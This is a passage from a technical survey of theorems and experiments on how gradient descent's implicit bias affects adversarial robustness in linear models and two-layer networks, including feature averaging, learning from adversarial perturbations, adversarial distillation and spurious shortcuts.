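If a linear classifier without a constant term can fit every training example, the logistic loss has no minimum, because scaling up weights that fit the data always lowers the loss. Under gradient descent, the weights keep growing and their direction approaches the max-margin direction. Feng and Paudice (2026), in *Adversarial Training with Large Step Sizes*, credit the proof of this convergence in direction to Soudry and colleagues (2018) and Ji and Telgarsky (2018).

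The max-margin boundary lies as far as possible from the nearest training example, so gradient descent, even without adversarial training, approaches the linear classifier that best resists ℓ2 attacks on the training set. This advantage does not always extend to new examples. In the earlier case with as many examples as features, the max-margin classifier lost more accuracy under attack than simple averaging did.

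Resistance to ℓ∞ attacks depends on the margin divided by ‖w‖₁, not ‖w‖₂, so the classifier that best resists them can be very different from the one that best resists ℓ2 attacks. Suppose the training set consists of one example and its mirror image with the opposite label. One feature has the value 1 and 10,000 others have the value 0.02. Gradient descent started from zero keeps the weights proportional to the feature values. This classifier withstands ℓ2 attacks of up to about 2.24, which is the best possible, but an ℓ∞ attack of 0.025 changes its predictions. A classifier that uses only the first feature withstands attacks of up to 1 in either norm.

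Coordinate descent, which changes only the weight with the largest gradient at each step, finds the classifier that uses only the first feature. Coordinate descent and gradient descent are both forms of steepest descent, which takes whichever step of a given size lowers the loss fastest. The size of a step is its ℓ2 norm in gradient descent and its ℓ1 norm in coordinate descent.

Tsilivis, Frank and colleagues (2024), in *The Price of Implicit Bias in Adversarially Robust Generalization*, extend this picture to adversarial training. They use the exponential loss and infinitesimal steps, and assume that some linear classifier fits the training set even under attack. Steepest descent in the ℓr norm then approaches the direction of the weights that minimise ‖w‖r subject to

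y(w·x) − ε‖w‖∗ ≥ 1 for every training example

This is the same as minimising ‖w‖r + λ‖w‖∗ subject to clean margins of at least 1, where λ grows with ε. A larger ε therefore gives more weight to the attack norm relative to the algorithm's norm. At the largest ε for which the training set is still separable, every algorithm in the family finds the same classifier. In the example above, an ℓ∞ budget of 0.03 is enough to make gradient descent drop the 10,000 weak features.

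At smaller budgets, the choice of algorithm can make a large difference on new data. For ℓ∞ attacks, the error bounds of Tsilivis and colleagues contain a term proportional to ε‖w*‖₂√d for gradient descent and to ε‖w*‖₁ for coordinate descent, where w* is the true rule. If the rule gives four of 512 features a weight of 1 and the rest 0, these terms are about 45ε and 4ε. If it gives all 512 a weight of 1, both are 512ε. When the rule uses all the features but each input has only a few nonzero ones, the overall bound is lower for gradient descent.

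The bounds are only a rough guide. In simulations where the rule and the inputs each had 512 nonzero entries, the two algorithms had similar gaps between training and test accuracy after ordinary training. After adversarial training on few examples, the gap under attack was more than 20 percentage points larger for gradient descent, although the bounds had suggested that the gaps would be about equal.

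Writing each weight as a difference of two squares, w = u² − v², can also make gradient descent act like coordinate descent. The model can still represent the same classifiers, but the smallest value of u² + v² that produces a weight w is |w|, so a tendency toward short u and v becomes a tendency toward a small ‖w‖₁. In the simulations, this version was much more robust on new data than ordinary gradient descent.

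A mismatch between the norms does not always change how much a model relies on a spurious feature. In the earlier geometric-skew example, the weights on the bird and the background keep a 4:1 ratio under every ℓ∞ budget below 0.6, as they did under ℓ2 attacks. The hardest matching and hardest conflicting examples determine this ratio, and the attack lowers both margins by the same amount.

### Adversarial training with large steps

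Infinitesimal steps make proofs easier, but training in practice uses finite ones. Feng and Paudice analyse ℓ∞ adversarial training of a linear model with the logistic loss and a constant step of any size. If the training set is separable under attack, gradient descent still approaches the robust max-margin direction, which minimises ‖w‖₂ under the constraints above. Li, Fang and colleagues (2020) had proved this only for steps that become exponentially small as the number of features grows.

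The distance between the two directions shrinks slowly. After t steps, it is at most a constant times ln ln t / ln t, and a training set of two examples attains this rate. On that set, the formula gives a distance of about 0.19 after a million steps and 0.15 after a billion.

The loss can also behave worse than in ordinary training, where a well-chosen large step size makes it fall faster. For any ε below 2 and any large enough number of steps T, Feng and Paudice construct a training set on which the adversarial loss after T steps stays above a positive constant, whatever the step size. The set contains a single example with one feature of size 2 and 16T⁴ features of size 1/(4T²). The best weight on each tiny feature is zero, but gradient steps keep overshooting zero in both directions. Each overshoot adds to ‖w‖₁, and together the overshoots raise the loss by more than the large feature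 lowers it.

This worst-case example is artificial. It needs 1.6 billion features for T = 100 and ε = 1. On any fixed separable training set, the loss eventually falls roughly as 1/t.

### Margin conditions in two-layer networks

Nobody has a general formula for the weights that gradient descent finds in a two-layer ReLU network. But the network has a useful property: multiplying all its parameters by c multiplies its output by c². Lyu and Li (2019) and Ji and Telgarsky (2020) used this to describe the end of training. Once gradient descent with infinitesimal steps fits every training example, under the logistic or exponential loss, the direction of the parameters approaches a point that meets the first-order conditions for this problem:

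minimise ‖θ‖₂² subject to yᵢf(xᵢ) ≥ 1 for every training example

Here θ contains the weights and constants of both layers. The conditions, known as the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker or KKT conditions, require the hidden units to satisfy

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼxᵢ

bⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsᵢⱼ

sᵢⱼ is 1 if example i activates unit j and 0 if it doesn't. Exactly at the threshold, it can take any value between 0 and 1. The multipliers λᵢ are never negative, and are zero for examples with a margin above 1. Each unit's weights are therefore a weighted sum of the training examples that activate it.

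Many networks can meet these conditions, and some are not even local minima of ‖θ‖₂². The conditions are still enough to prove fragility if every network that meets them is fragile. Vardi, Yehudai and Shamir (2022), in *Gradient Methods Provably Converge to Non-Robust Networks*, proved this for nearly orthogonal training examples.

Short weights and a large distance to the boundary go together in a linear model but can conflict in a two-layer network. Suppose there are 10,000 input dimensions and 10,000 training examples, half in each class. Each example has the value 100 in its own coordinate and zero elsewhere. The following three networks all give every example a margin of 1. The third column gives the smallest squared length of any parameters that produce the same function, and the last gives the length of the ℓ2 attack needed to flip an answer.

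| Network | Hidden units | ‖θ‖₂² | Attack needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| One unit per example, with a negative constant | 10,000 | 20,004 | at least 50 |
| One unit per example, no constants | 10,000 | 200 | 1.4 |
| One unit per class, using the sum of its examples | 2 | 2.8 | 1.0 |

Vardi and colleagues use the first two networks as their example, and the third is a natural extension. In the first network, the negative constant switches each unit off except near its own example, so a perturbation shorter than 50 can affect only one unit. Without the constants, every example lies exactly on the threshold of all the other units, and a small perturbation can activate 5,000 units of the wrong class at once. The constants that make the first network robust also account for nearly all its length. The two-unit network is by far the shortest and the most fragile. Training doesn't always reach the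 shortest network, but the comparison shows why a preference for short parameters works against robustness here.

### Nearly orthogonal examples and clusters

The theorem of Vardi and colleagues covers n examples of length √d, where the largest inner product p between two of them (ignoring its sign) is small enough that

n ≤ (d + 1) / (3(p + 1))

A robust network with one unit per example always exists in this case, and flipping its answer takes a perturbation of length proportional to √d. But for every network that meets the margin conditions, a perturbation of order √(d/n) is enough to flip the answer if each class makes up a fixed share of the examples. The attack moves each example against its label along Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ, so the same direction works for every example and every such network. When n is proportional to d, the length of this perturbation doesn't grow with d.

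The proof first uses near-orthogonality to show that every example has a margin of exactly 1. Moving a positive example in the direction −Σᵢ yᵢxᵢ then never raises the input of a unit with a positive output weight, but it does raise the inputs of units with negative output weights. The first part of the move brings all the units with negative output weights to their thresholds, and the rest lowers the network's output by at least 2, from 1 to −1 or below.

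The limit on n keeps the number of training examples below the number of dimensions, d, but the effect seems to hold for larger training sets too. Vardi and colleagues trained networks on random points with random labels, with d up to 1,000 and as many as d^1.5 examples. At least 92% of the examples ended up within 10% of the smallest margin, and perturbations along a single direction, with size well below √d, flipped the predictions for all of these. Changing the width from 100 to 8,000 units made almost no difference.

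Frei, Vardi and colleagues (2023) proved a similar result for attacks on new examples, rather than training examples, in *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias*. Their data come from K clusters, each with a centre of length √d, a single label, and Gaussian noise with a standard deviation σ of at most 1 in each dimension. The centres must be nearly orthogonal, and the training set needs at least K(ln d)² examples, enough to include some from every cluster.

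Every network that meets the margin conditions then classifies new examples almost perfectly, however wide it is, so training doesn't overfit harmfully. But if each class has a fixed share of the clusters, a perturbation of order √(d/K) flips nearly all of these networks' answers. A network with one unit per cluster, where each unit has weights 4μ/d for its cluster's centre μ and a constant term of −2, withstands perturbations of up to √d/8. If the clusters are tight, even copying the label of the nearest training example is robust to perturbations of order √d.

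The exact condition on the data is demanding:

K(p + 4σ√d ln d + 1) ≤ (d − 4σ√d ln d + 1) / 10

where p is now the largest inner product between two centres. With σ = 1 and exactly orthogonal centres, two clusters already require about 1.4 million dimensions, and ten require about 50 million. Tighter clusters need far fewer. With σ = 1/√d, 10,000 dimensions are enough for 26 clusters. The condition is sufficient for the proof, so the effect may well occur without it.

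### Averaging over clusters

The margin conditions are enough to prove that the trained network is fragile, but not to determine which network training produces. In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) follow gradient descent step by step and find that the network learns averages of the cluster centres in each class. They fix the output weights and start the first layer close to zero. After a finite number of steps, the weight vector of every unit with a positive output weight points almost exactly along the sum of the positive class's cluster centres, and that of every other unit along the sum for the negative class.

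Early in training, the network's output is close to zero for every example, so all examples have nearly equal weight in the gradient. A unit with a positive output weight moves toward the positive examples that activate it and away from the negative ones. Because of the noise, some examples from every cluster activate it at the start. The unit therefore soon moves toward the centres of all the positive clusters at once, and it doesn't specialise in one because two-class labels don't distinguish between clusters of the same class.

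The result is nearly a linear classifier. It reacts to small movements along all K centres at once, and K such movements combine into a perturbation only √K times as long as each one. A network with one unit per cluster and negative constants would react only to movement along one centre.

Li and colleagues also proved that more detailed labels can prevent the averaging. If the training labels identify the cluster instead of the class, gradient descent learns one centre per group of units. Adding up the predicted probabilities within each class then gives a two-class classifier that withstands perturbations of order √d. This robustness depends on the training algorithm as well as the labels. A fragile network that mixes each centre with the sum for its class also fits the cluster labels almost perfectly, but gradient descent doesn't learn it. In tests on handwritten digits and small photographs,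 deep networks trained with ten labels were also more robust on a two-class task than networks trained with two.

The theorem requires the number of dimensions, d, to be at least a constant times K¹⁰, where K is the number of clusters. That is ten billion times the constant for ten clusters. In a simulation with ten clusters, 3,072 dimensions and 1,000 examples, the units still learned averages.

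### Changing the activation

Averaging isn't inevitable even with two-class labels. Min and Vidal (2024), in *Can Implicit Bias Imply Adversarial Robustness?*, replace the ReLU with a polynomial version. Apart from its output weight, a unit with weights w contributes

σ(w·x)ᵖ / ‖w‖₂ᵖ⁻¹

With p = 1 this is the ordinary ReLU. For inputs of length 1, a larger p multiplies the ReLU's output by the (p − 1)th power of the cosine of the angle between w and x, so a unit responds mainly to inputs close in direction to w.

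This changes which directions the units learn. Suppose that the cluster centres are orthogonal and that a positive unit has cosines c₁ > c₂ > 0 with two positive centres. Early in training, the pull toward each centre is proportional to cᵖ⁻¹. The ratio c₁/c₂ therefore grows or shrinks at a relative rate proportional to

c₁ᵖ⁻² − c₂ᵖ⁻²

For p = 1 this is negative, so the cosines become equal and the unit learns the average. For p = 2 the ratio doesn't change. For p = 3 the ratio grows, and the unit ends up at the centre it was closest to.

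Min and Vidal calculated the robustness of the two resulting classifiers for K orthogonal centres of length 1 and little noise. The averaging classifier fails at an attack length of about 1/√K, while the classifier with one direction per cluster withstands attacks of length up to about 0.71. No classifier can do better on every cluster, since 0.71 is half the distance between two centres. For ten clusters, the averaging classifier fails at 0.32, which is only 2.2 times smaller, but this factor grows with √K.

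Those calculations concern two explicit classifiers. In 2024, it was still a conjecture that training finds them. An analysis of the early phase of training and simulations with ten clusters in 1,000 dimensions supported it. Li and colleagues have since proved the ReLU case for fixed output weights. For the polynomial case, *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks* (Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran, 2026) cites a 2025 proof by Min and Vidal that gradient descent with infinitesimal steps finds a robust classifier.

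The polynomial activation also helped on real images. When Min and Vidal trained two-layer networks to tell even digits from odd ones, a larger p made the networks more robust to ℓ∞ attacks and slightly more accurate on clean images. The units did not learn individual digits, however, so the theory doesn't fully explain the improvement. If p is very large, though, nearly every unit's output vanishes and training stalls.

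### How slowly robustness can arrive

A proof about the limit of training can hide a very long wait. Smorodinsky and colleagues study the smallest network where this occurs, with one input and two ReLU units:

f(x) = σ(w₁x + b₁) − σ(w₂x + b₂)

The training set has one example at −1 with label −1 and one at +1 with label +1, so the most robust boundary is at zero. Gradient descent moves the boundary toward zero, but for almost every starting point that fits both examples with a loss below 0.5, the remaining distance shrinks only in proportion to 1/ln t.

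Late in training, the boundary is at

(b₂ − b₁) / (w₁ − w₂)

The numerator settles at a value that depends on the initial weights, while the denominator grows like ln t. If training starts with w₁ = 2.8, w₂ = −0.2 and both constants at zero, the boundary starts at zero, but training moves it to about 0.21 within a few hundred steps of size 0.1. It is still at 0.15 after 10,000 steps and at 0.085 after ten million, and it would take more than 10⁵⁶ steps to come within 0.01 of zero.

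How much this matters depends on how close to the optimum the network needs to be. After 10,000 steps, it already withstands perturbations 85% as large as the best possible. On the clustered data of Frei and colleagues, however, training converges to a fragile network, so training longer doesn't help.

### Fragility that needs no training

Networks with random weights are already fragile. Consider a wide two-layer ReLU network with k units, output weights of ±1/√k, and Gaussian first-layer weights with variance 1/d. For an input of length √d, each unit's input has variance 1, so the network's output has a standard deviation of about 0.71. The gradient of the output with respect to the input also has a length of about 0.71. A perturbation of length about 1 is therefore typically enough to flip the sign of the output, because it barely changes any single unit's input and so leaves the gradient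 nearly constant. In 10,000 dimensions, the input has length 100, so the perturbation is only about 1% as long as the input.

*Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces* (Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi, 2023) summarises how this estimate became a theorem. Daniely and Shacham (2020) proved it for random networks in which each layer is much narrower than the one before. Bubeck and colleagues (2021) removed that restriction for two-layer networks, and later work extended the result to deeper networks and other activations. But training changes the weights, so none of these results apply directly to a trained network.

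Melamed and colleagues found a case where part of the random initialization survives training. Suppose all the data lie in a lower-dimensional linear subspace of the input space. Each gradient step adds multiples of the training inputs to a unit's weights, and these inputs have no component orthogonal to the subspace. The weights' components in the orthogonal directions therefore keep their random initial values, however long training lasts.

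A perturbation in those directions moves the input away from all the data of either class, but it can still change the answer. With high probability, the network's gradient in the unused directions has a length of at least

√(½ × share of active units × share of unused dimensions)

If both shares are one half, this is 0.35. The gradient alone suggests that flipping the sign of the network's output takes a perturbation at most about three times as large as that output. The proved bound on the perturbation is much looser and applies only to narrow networks, with at most eight hidden units for images with 3,072 values.

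Real images fit the assumption only approximately. In CIFAR-10, 216 of the 3,072 directions account for 95% of the variance, but the other directions contain the rest, so training changes the weights there somewhat.

This kind of fragility has simple remedies. Smaller initial weights make the leftover component smaller, and an ℓ2 penalty shrinks it by the same factor at every step. If that factor is 0.9999 and d = 10,000, about 50,000 steps reduce the gradient in the unused directions to 1/√d or less. Melamed and colleagues found in experiments that smaller initial weights made networks more robust to perturbations outside the data subspace but had almost no effect on perturbations within it. This finding fits the results on clusters, where the fragile direction is a combination of the cluster centres and units learn averages precisely when the initial weights are small.

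### What each theorem assumes

Some of the results need stronger assumptions about the data and the training than others. Near-orthogonality means the conditions given above, and "in the limit" means that training continues forever.

| Result | Data | Model and training |
|---|---|---|
| Tsilivis and colleagues, robust max-margin direction | Separable under attack | Linear; exponential loss; infinitesimal steps; in the limit |
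| Feng and Paudice, large steps | Separable under ℓ∞ attack | Linear; logistic loss; any constant step |
| Vardi and colleagues, fragile on training examples | Nearly orthogonal examples of length √d | Both layers trained; any width; infinitesimal steps; in the limit |
| Frei and colleagues, fragile on new examples | Nearly orthogonal clusters; enough examples to cover all K, but not exponentially many | Both layers trained; any width; infinitesimal steps; in the limit |
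| Li and colleagues, averaging | Orthogonal clusters with unit noise; d of order K¹⁰ and n of order K⁷ or more | First layer trained; width proportional to K; tiny initial weights and steps; finite time |
| Min and Vidal, critical attack lengths | Orthogonal clusters with little noise | Explicit classifiers, not trained ones |
| Smorodinsky and colleagues, slow convergence | Two examples in one dimension | Two units; fixed output weights; steps of at most 0.5 |
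| Melamed and colleagues, unused directions | Exactly in a linear subspace | First layer trained; no constants; standard initial weights |

The theorems on clusters do not cover the biased data of the earlier sections. In the Gaussian model of birds and backgrounds, waterbirds on water and landbirds on land have exactly opposite means, as do waterbirds on land and landbirds on water. Opposite means are as far from orthogonal as possible, so it remains open whether averaging makes a network rely more on the background.

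## Two-layer networks trained on perturbed or biased data

The theorems about two-layer networks in the previous section describe ordinary training on clean data without a spurious feature. Other theorems cover training on perturbed inputs, and a recent one covers training on biased data. They confirm several conclusions from linear models, but nobody seems to have published a theorem for data that are both adversarially perturbed and biased.

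### Learning from wrong labels

The wrong-label procedure from the first section tests whether adversarial perturbations contain useful features. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) perturbed each training image until an ordinary network assigned it to a random target class, then labeled the image with that class.

A new network trained only on these images classified 63.3% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test images correctly, compared with 95.3% after training on the original data. On Restricted ImageNet, a set of larger photographs, the figures were 87.9% and 96.6%. Perturbations can also slightly strengthen visible features, but Ilyas and colleagues cite work by Goh in which this effect explained only a small amount of accuracy.

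In a second version, the target depended on the original class, so all images of one class got the same wrong label. A network that learned the visible features would then fail on ordinary images. The trained network still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and 64.4% on Restricted ImageNet. The perturbations must therefore contain features that predict the class of ordinary images. This isn't true of all adversarial perturbations, because Nakkiran constructed some that a network cannot learn from.

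The linear case explains why random targets work. Let t be a random label of +1 or −1, and let the perturbation be εt w/‖w‖₂, where w is the first classifier's weight vector. The average of t times the perturbed input is εw/‖w‖₂, because t² = 1 and t is independent of the original input. The mean-difference classifier trained on these data therefore points in the same direction as w.

With two classes and all labels flipped, the visible features counteract the perturbation. For example, suppose one robust feature has a mean product of 1 with the true label and 10,000 fragile features each have a mean product of 0.02, all with unit noise. If every feature is shifted by 0.03 toward the flipped label, the mean product with the flipped label is −0.97 for the robust feature and +0.01 for each fragile feature. A mean-difference classifier trained on this data uses the robust feature in the wrong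 direction, but the fragile features together outweigh it, and accuracy on clean data is 77%.

### Why a perturbation is a sum of training examples

*Theoretical Understanding of Learning from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) proved that a two-layer network can learn successfully from wrong labels. Its units use the leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative numbers by a small slope γ instead of replacing them with zero. The network has k units and no bias terms, and its output weights are fixed at ±1/√k. Gradient descent with infinitesimal steps trains the first layer for infinite time.

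The margin conditions from the previous section show what the perturbation looks like. Write sⱼ(x) for the slope of unit j at input x, which is 1 or γ. Up to scale, the trained weights are

wⱼ = aⱼ Σᵢ λᵢyᵢsⱼ(xᵢ)xᵢ

An ℓ2 attacker who takes a gradient step moves along the gradient of the output with respect to the input, which is Σⱼ aⱼsⱼ(x)wⱼ. Inserting the weights gives

Σᵢ λᵢyᵢK(x, xᵢ)xᵢ, with K(x, xᵢ) = Σⱼ aⱼ²sⱼ(x)sⱼ(xᵢ)

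K is always positive because it is a sum of products of squares and positive slopes. The perturbation is therefore a weighted sum of the training examples, with a plus sign for waterbirds and a minus sign for landbirds. If the examples are nearly orthogonal, these terms don't cancel, so a perturbation toward "waterbird" has a positive inner product with the training waterbirds that have nonzero weight and a negative one with the landbirds that do, even if it looks like noise.

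### Orthogonal examples

Frei and others proved earlier that a leaky ReLU network trained on nearly orthogonal examples classifies any input z by the sign of v·z, where v = Σᵢ λᵢyᵢxᵢ and every λᵢ is positive. The trained network therefore has a linear decision boundary, even though the network itself is nonlinear.

Kumano and colleagues attack this boundary. Each perturbed example is xᵢ + εtᵢv/‖v‖₂, with the stored label tᵢ. If the perturbed examples are still nearly orthogonal, the theorem also applies to the second network, with new multipliers λ′ᵢ. Since tᵢ² = 1, every example contributes the same vector εv/‖v‖₂, and the second network's answer is the sign of

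Σᵢ λ′ᵢtᵢ(xᵢ·z) / Σᵢ λ′ᵢ + ε(v·z)/‖v‖₂

The first term comes from the mislabelled images, and the second always has the same sign as the first network's output. With random labels, the contributions to the first term partly cancel. For inputs that correlate weakly with many training examples, the second term eventually dominates as the number of examples n and the dimension d grow. It may not dominate for an input that closely resembles a single training image, and the second network may then output the wrong label it learned for that image.

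The theorem's conditions are very strict. For exactly orthogonal examples of equal length √d, its constants allow an ε of at most about 0.008√(d/n). With 10,000 dimensions and 100 examples, that is 0.08 for an input of length 100. Near-orthogonality also requires n to be no larger than d, which rules out CIFAR-10, with its 50,000 training images of 3,072 values each. If all labels in a two-class task are flipped, the two terms have opposite signs, and the perturbation term outweighs the other only when ε exceeds roughly √(d/n), well above the theorem's limit. The theorem therefore doesn't explain the second experiment of Ilyas and colleagues.

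Kumano and colleagues also added perturbations to random noise instead of images, which removes any visible content. In a simulation with 10,000 dimensions and 10,000 noise samples, the second network classified 99% of the original data correctly without having seen any of it. With 100 dimensions, its accuracy was 63%. Training on noise without perturbations gave about 50%. On real data, training on perturbed noise gave about 30% accuracy for handwritten digits but only 10% for CIFAR-10, which is chance level.

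### Wide networks

*Wide Two-Layer Networks can Learn from Adversarial Perturbations* (Kumano, Kera and Yamasaki, 2024) drops the assumption that the data are orthogonal but requires a very wide network. The output weights are again frozen, but the hidden units can have bias terms, the activation can be an ordinary ReLU, and training can stop at any time. The attacker takes one gradient step of any length.

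In this lazy regime, nearly all units keep the slopes they had at the start. K then becomes an average over random weights, written Φ. For the ReLU, Φ(x, xᵢ) is the probability that a random unit is active on both inputs. After training for time T on the linear loss, the perturbation of x is parallel to

(T/n) Σᵢ yᵢΦ(x, xᵢ)xᵢ + remainder

The remainder comes mainly from the random initial weights. Its length grows at most logarithmically, while the sum can have a length of order T√d, so the class information is clearest in high dimensions and after long training.

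The two networks agree at an input z if z is far enough from both decision boundaries and the main terms of their outputs have the same sign at z. The signs can differ because the nonlinearity weights the training examples differently in the two networks. As γ approaches 1, the networks become linear, Φ becomes constant, and the disagreement disappears.

For the linear loss, the theorem requires the width to exceed d² times the square of the total training time, up to constants and logarithms. For CIFAR-10, d² alone is over nine million, but a width of about 100 was enough in simulations with Gaussian data. Kumano and colleagues also note that their theorem explains only low-level features, since a perturbation in this model consists of raw training images. Deep networks can build more abstract features.

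### Wrong labels on Waterbirds

If Φ is roughly constant, the sum above is proportional to the vector of mean products. In the Gaussian model of birds and backgrounds, this vector is (μ₁, (2ζ − 1)μ₂), so a perturbation toward "waterbird" adds some of the water background as well as some of the bird. Training on such perturbations with random labels should then reproduce the first model's reliance on the background.

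In *Training on Plausible Counterfactuals Removes Spurious Correlations*, Sadiku, Chitranshi and colleagues (2025) ran this kind of experiment on Waterbirds with a deep network. Ordinary training gave 65.0% accuracy on the worst group, while training on mislabelled perturbed images gave 56.6% for ℓ2 perturbations and 61.7% for ℓ∞. The results vary by about two points between runs, so the ℓ∞ difference is less certain. The networks trained on perturbed images inherited the reliance on backgrounds and perhaps increased it.

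A third kind of perturbation raised worst-group accuracy to 76.1%. It changes few pixels and moves the image toward regions where images of the target class are estimated to be common. Sadiku and colleagues have no theorem that explains the improvement. The paper also describes the labels both as always wrong and as random, which can't both be true with two classes. The difference matters because always-wrong labels would train the network to avoid the original background as well as the original bird.

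### Robust and fragile features in adversarial training

*Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (Li and Li, 2024) studies adversarial training, which keeps the original labels, in a two-layer convolutional network. The network applies the same filters to every patch of an image and adds up the results. Each patch contains one of two features that identify the class. The robust feature, like a cat's ears, is strong but appears in few patches, while the fragile feature, like a faint texture, is weak but appears in many. The activation is a smoothed ReLU that is cubic near zero, and only the filters are trained.

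Suppose a filter has weight A on the robust feature and B on the fragile one. Early in ordinary training, the weights grow at rates proportional to

A² × (sum of α³ over robust patches)

B² × (sum of β³ over fragile patches)

where α and β are the strengths of the features. In the simulation by Li and Li, each image had one robust patch of strength 2 and 15 fragile patches of strength 1, so the sums are 8 and 15. Because each weight speeds up its own growth, this modest difference has a large effect. If A and B start equal and these equations held throughout, B would reach infinity when A had grown only 2.1-fold. In the actual network, the loss becomes small once B is large, and both weights nearly stop growing.

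Li and Li prove that ordinary training on such data gives almost perfect clean accuracy and almost no robust accuracy. The theorem requires high dimension, many examples, and fragile patches that dominate by a growing factor. An attacker who doesn't know the network's weights can still make the network misclassify an example by adding a perturbation that replaces the fragile feature with that of another class.

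Under adversarial training, the attack reduces both growth rates. While the weights are small, the gradient with respect to the input is small, so the attack hardly changes the image and the network first learns the fragile feature. As B grows, the attack strengthens until it cancels that feature, and B stops growing. The attack's budget is too small to cancel the robust feature. With ε = 1.2 in the simulation, the attack removes at most 60% of it, so A still grows, at 0.4³, or about 6%, of its earlier rate. The final network has almost perfect robust accuracy.

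In the simulation, robust accuracy stayed at zero until about epoch 150 and then rose. The delay is partly due to the attack method, which takes a single gradient step whose size depends on the gradient. In the noise-free version of the model, the fragile feature would disappear at once if the attacker used the full budget from the start.

The outcome agrees with the linear model of Tsipras and colleagues, where adversarial training also drops many weak features in favour of a strong one. By contrast, Allen-Zhu and Li (2020) proved in *Feature Purification* that, for another kind of data, a two-layer ReLU network learns most of each robust feature in ordinary training, and adversarial training only removes a small harmful part. Which description fits probably depends on whether the network needs the robust feature to classify the data in ordinary training. In Li and Li's data, the fragile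 feature is enough to identify the class, so the network has little left to learn from the robust one.

### Robust tuning of the output layer

If ordinary training finds all the useful features, training only the output layer adversarially may be enough. Mousavi-Hosseini, Javanmard and Erdogdu (2025), in *Robust Feature Learning for Multi-Index Models in High Dimensions*, prove this for regression when the expected label depends on only a few directions in the input. They assume that the label and the input's components along those directions are jointly independent of the input's other components.

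Under ℓ2 attacks and squared loss, the best robust predictor then needs only the same k directions as the best clean one. For any predictor f, let h be its average over the irrelevant coordinates. Restricting the attacker to changing the relevant coordinates without seeing the irrelevant ones can only lower f's loss. By independence, h at a shifted point is still the average of f there. An average squared error is at least the square of the average error, so f's loss under this restricted attack is at least as high as h's. The restriction doesn't lower h's loss, because h ignores the irrelevant coordinates.

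The training procedure therefore trains the first layer in the ordinary way until it finds the k directions. It then fixes that layer, draws random constants for the hidden units, and minimises the adversarial loss over the output weights. The number of extra examples needed for robustness depends on k, the budget and the desired accuracy, but not on d. Schmidt and colleagues found that this number grows with √d, but they studied ℓ∞ attacks, whose Euclidean length also grows with √d at a fixed budget.

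Mousavi-Hosseini and colleagues' theorem assumes that one can find the minimum of the adversarial loss, but doesn't show how to compute it. The loss is convex in the output weights, but there is no formula for the worst perturbation.

A spurious feature that correlates with the core feature violates the independence assumption, so the theorem is compatible with Moayeri and colleagues' finding that ℓ2 attacks can make a linear model use such a feature.

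### Why a robust teacher can fail

In adversarial distillation, a student network trains on attacked inputs but learns to match a robust teacher's probabilities instead of the hard labels. More robust teachers sometimes produce less robust students. Lee and Chung (2026), in *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*, trace this to training images that the student cannot learn robustly. They trained 60 ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 with six methods and found 5,217 training images that all 60 misclassified. For a larger architecture, the number was 1,559.

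The theory uses a two-layer student and data with two robust features. The student can learn one of them, but its weights on the other are always zero. After the student has learned the first feature, most examples have small losses and stop affecting the weights. The examples with the second feature still have large losses, and the student can reduce those losses only by memorising the examples' noise.

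Whether it does so depends on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability p and the student's margin is z, the slope of the loss with respect to z is

1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) − p

On an image the student cannot learn, z is close to zero, so the slope is about ½ − p. If the teacher is confident, with p near 1, training raises the student's margin by memorising noise, but if the teacher is unsure, with p = ½, the slope is close to zero and training has little such effect.

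Lee and Chung prove that, with a confident teacher or with ordinary adversarial training, a few unlearnable examples are enough to raise the robust test error to at least about 50%. With an unsure teacher, the error approaches zero over a training period long enough for memorisation in the other cases. The memorisation resembles the linear result of Sagawa and colleagues, in which a model memorises the examples that its main feature cannot explain. The theorem is less general because it assumes that training attacks can change only the patch with the signal, while test attacks can change every patch. Training therefore never penalises the memorised noise directly.

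The experiments support the idea that the teacher's confidence matters. Lee and Chung used five distillation methods to compare two teachers that differed greatly in how uncertain they were on the unlearnable images. The confident teacher's students ended with an average robust accuracy of 40.7%, which had fallen by 7.2 points from its peak under a somewhat weaker attack. The unsure teacher's students ended with 50.6% and had lost only 0.5 points.

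### A linear shortcut in the XOR problem

A two-layer network can use combinations of inputs that a linear classifier cannot, but a simple spurious feature may stop it from learning them. *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model* (LaBonte and Muthukumar, 2026) studies inputs with d coordinates, each +1 or −1. The label is −x₁x₂, which is +1 exactly when the first two coordinates differ (exclusive or, or XOR). The third coordinate agrees with the label in a fraction ζ of the examples, and the other coordinates are random.

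Neither x₁ nor x₂ alone correlates with the label, so a linear classifier can use only x₃. A ReLU network with four hidden units can compute the label exactly. Without the shortcut, stochastic gradient descent finds the XOR rule using a number of examples proportional to d, up to powers of log d.

LaBonte and Muthukumar prove that when the shortcut is present, the network doesn't learn the rule in a comparable number of steps. They train both layers on the logistic loss with fresh examples at every step. As d grows, accuracy approaches 100% on inputs where the shortcut matches the label and 0% on inputs where it conflicts. The theorem requires the share of conflicting examples, 1 − ζ, to be much smaller than 1/log d. It also requires small initial weights, large batches, and a width that exceeds a power of log d and grows at most polynomially with d.

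Training goes through three phases. With learning rate η, the first lasts about √(log d / d)/η steps, during which every unit's weight on x₃ takes the same sign as its output weight. In the second, which lasts about log log d/η steps, the weight on x₃ grows exponentially.

The XOR direction also grows in this phase, but much more slowly at first. While the network's output is small, the gradient on x₃ is roughly the output weight times ζ − ½, whatever the unit's other weights are. The gradient in the XOR direction depends on how much weight the unit already has there, which is initially smaller by a factor of about √d.

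The third phase takes up most of the training. Nearly all matching inputs have a margin close to some value γ̄, and nearly all conflicting ones have a margin close to −γ̄. The relative growth rate of the weight on x₃ is proportional to

ζ − 1/(1 + e^−γ̄)

This falls to zero at γ̄ = log(ζ/(1 − ζ)), the log odds that also appear in the linear models. If conflicting examples are rare enough, γ̄ stays below that value throughout the period the theorem covers, so reliance on the shortcut keeps increasing. As γ̄ grows, the gradient in the XOR direction weakens, because the examples that match the shortcut already have small losses.

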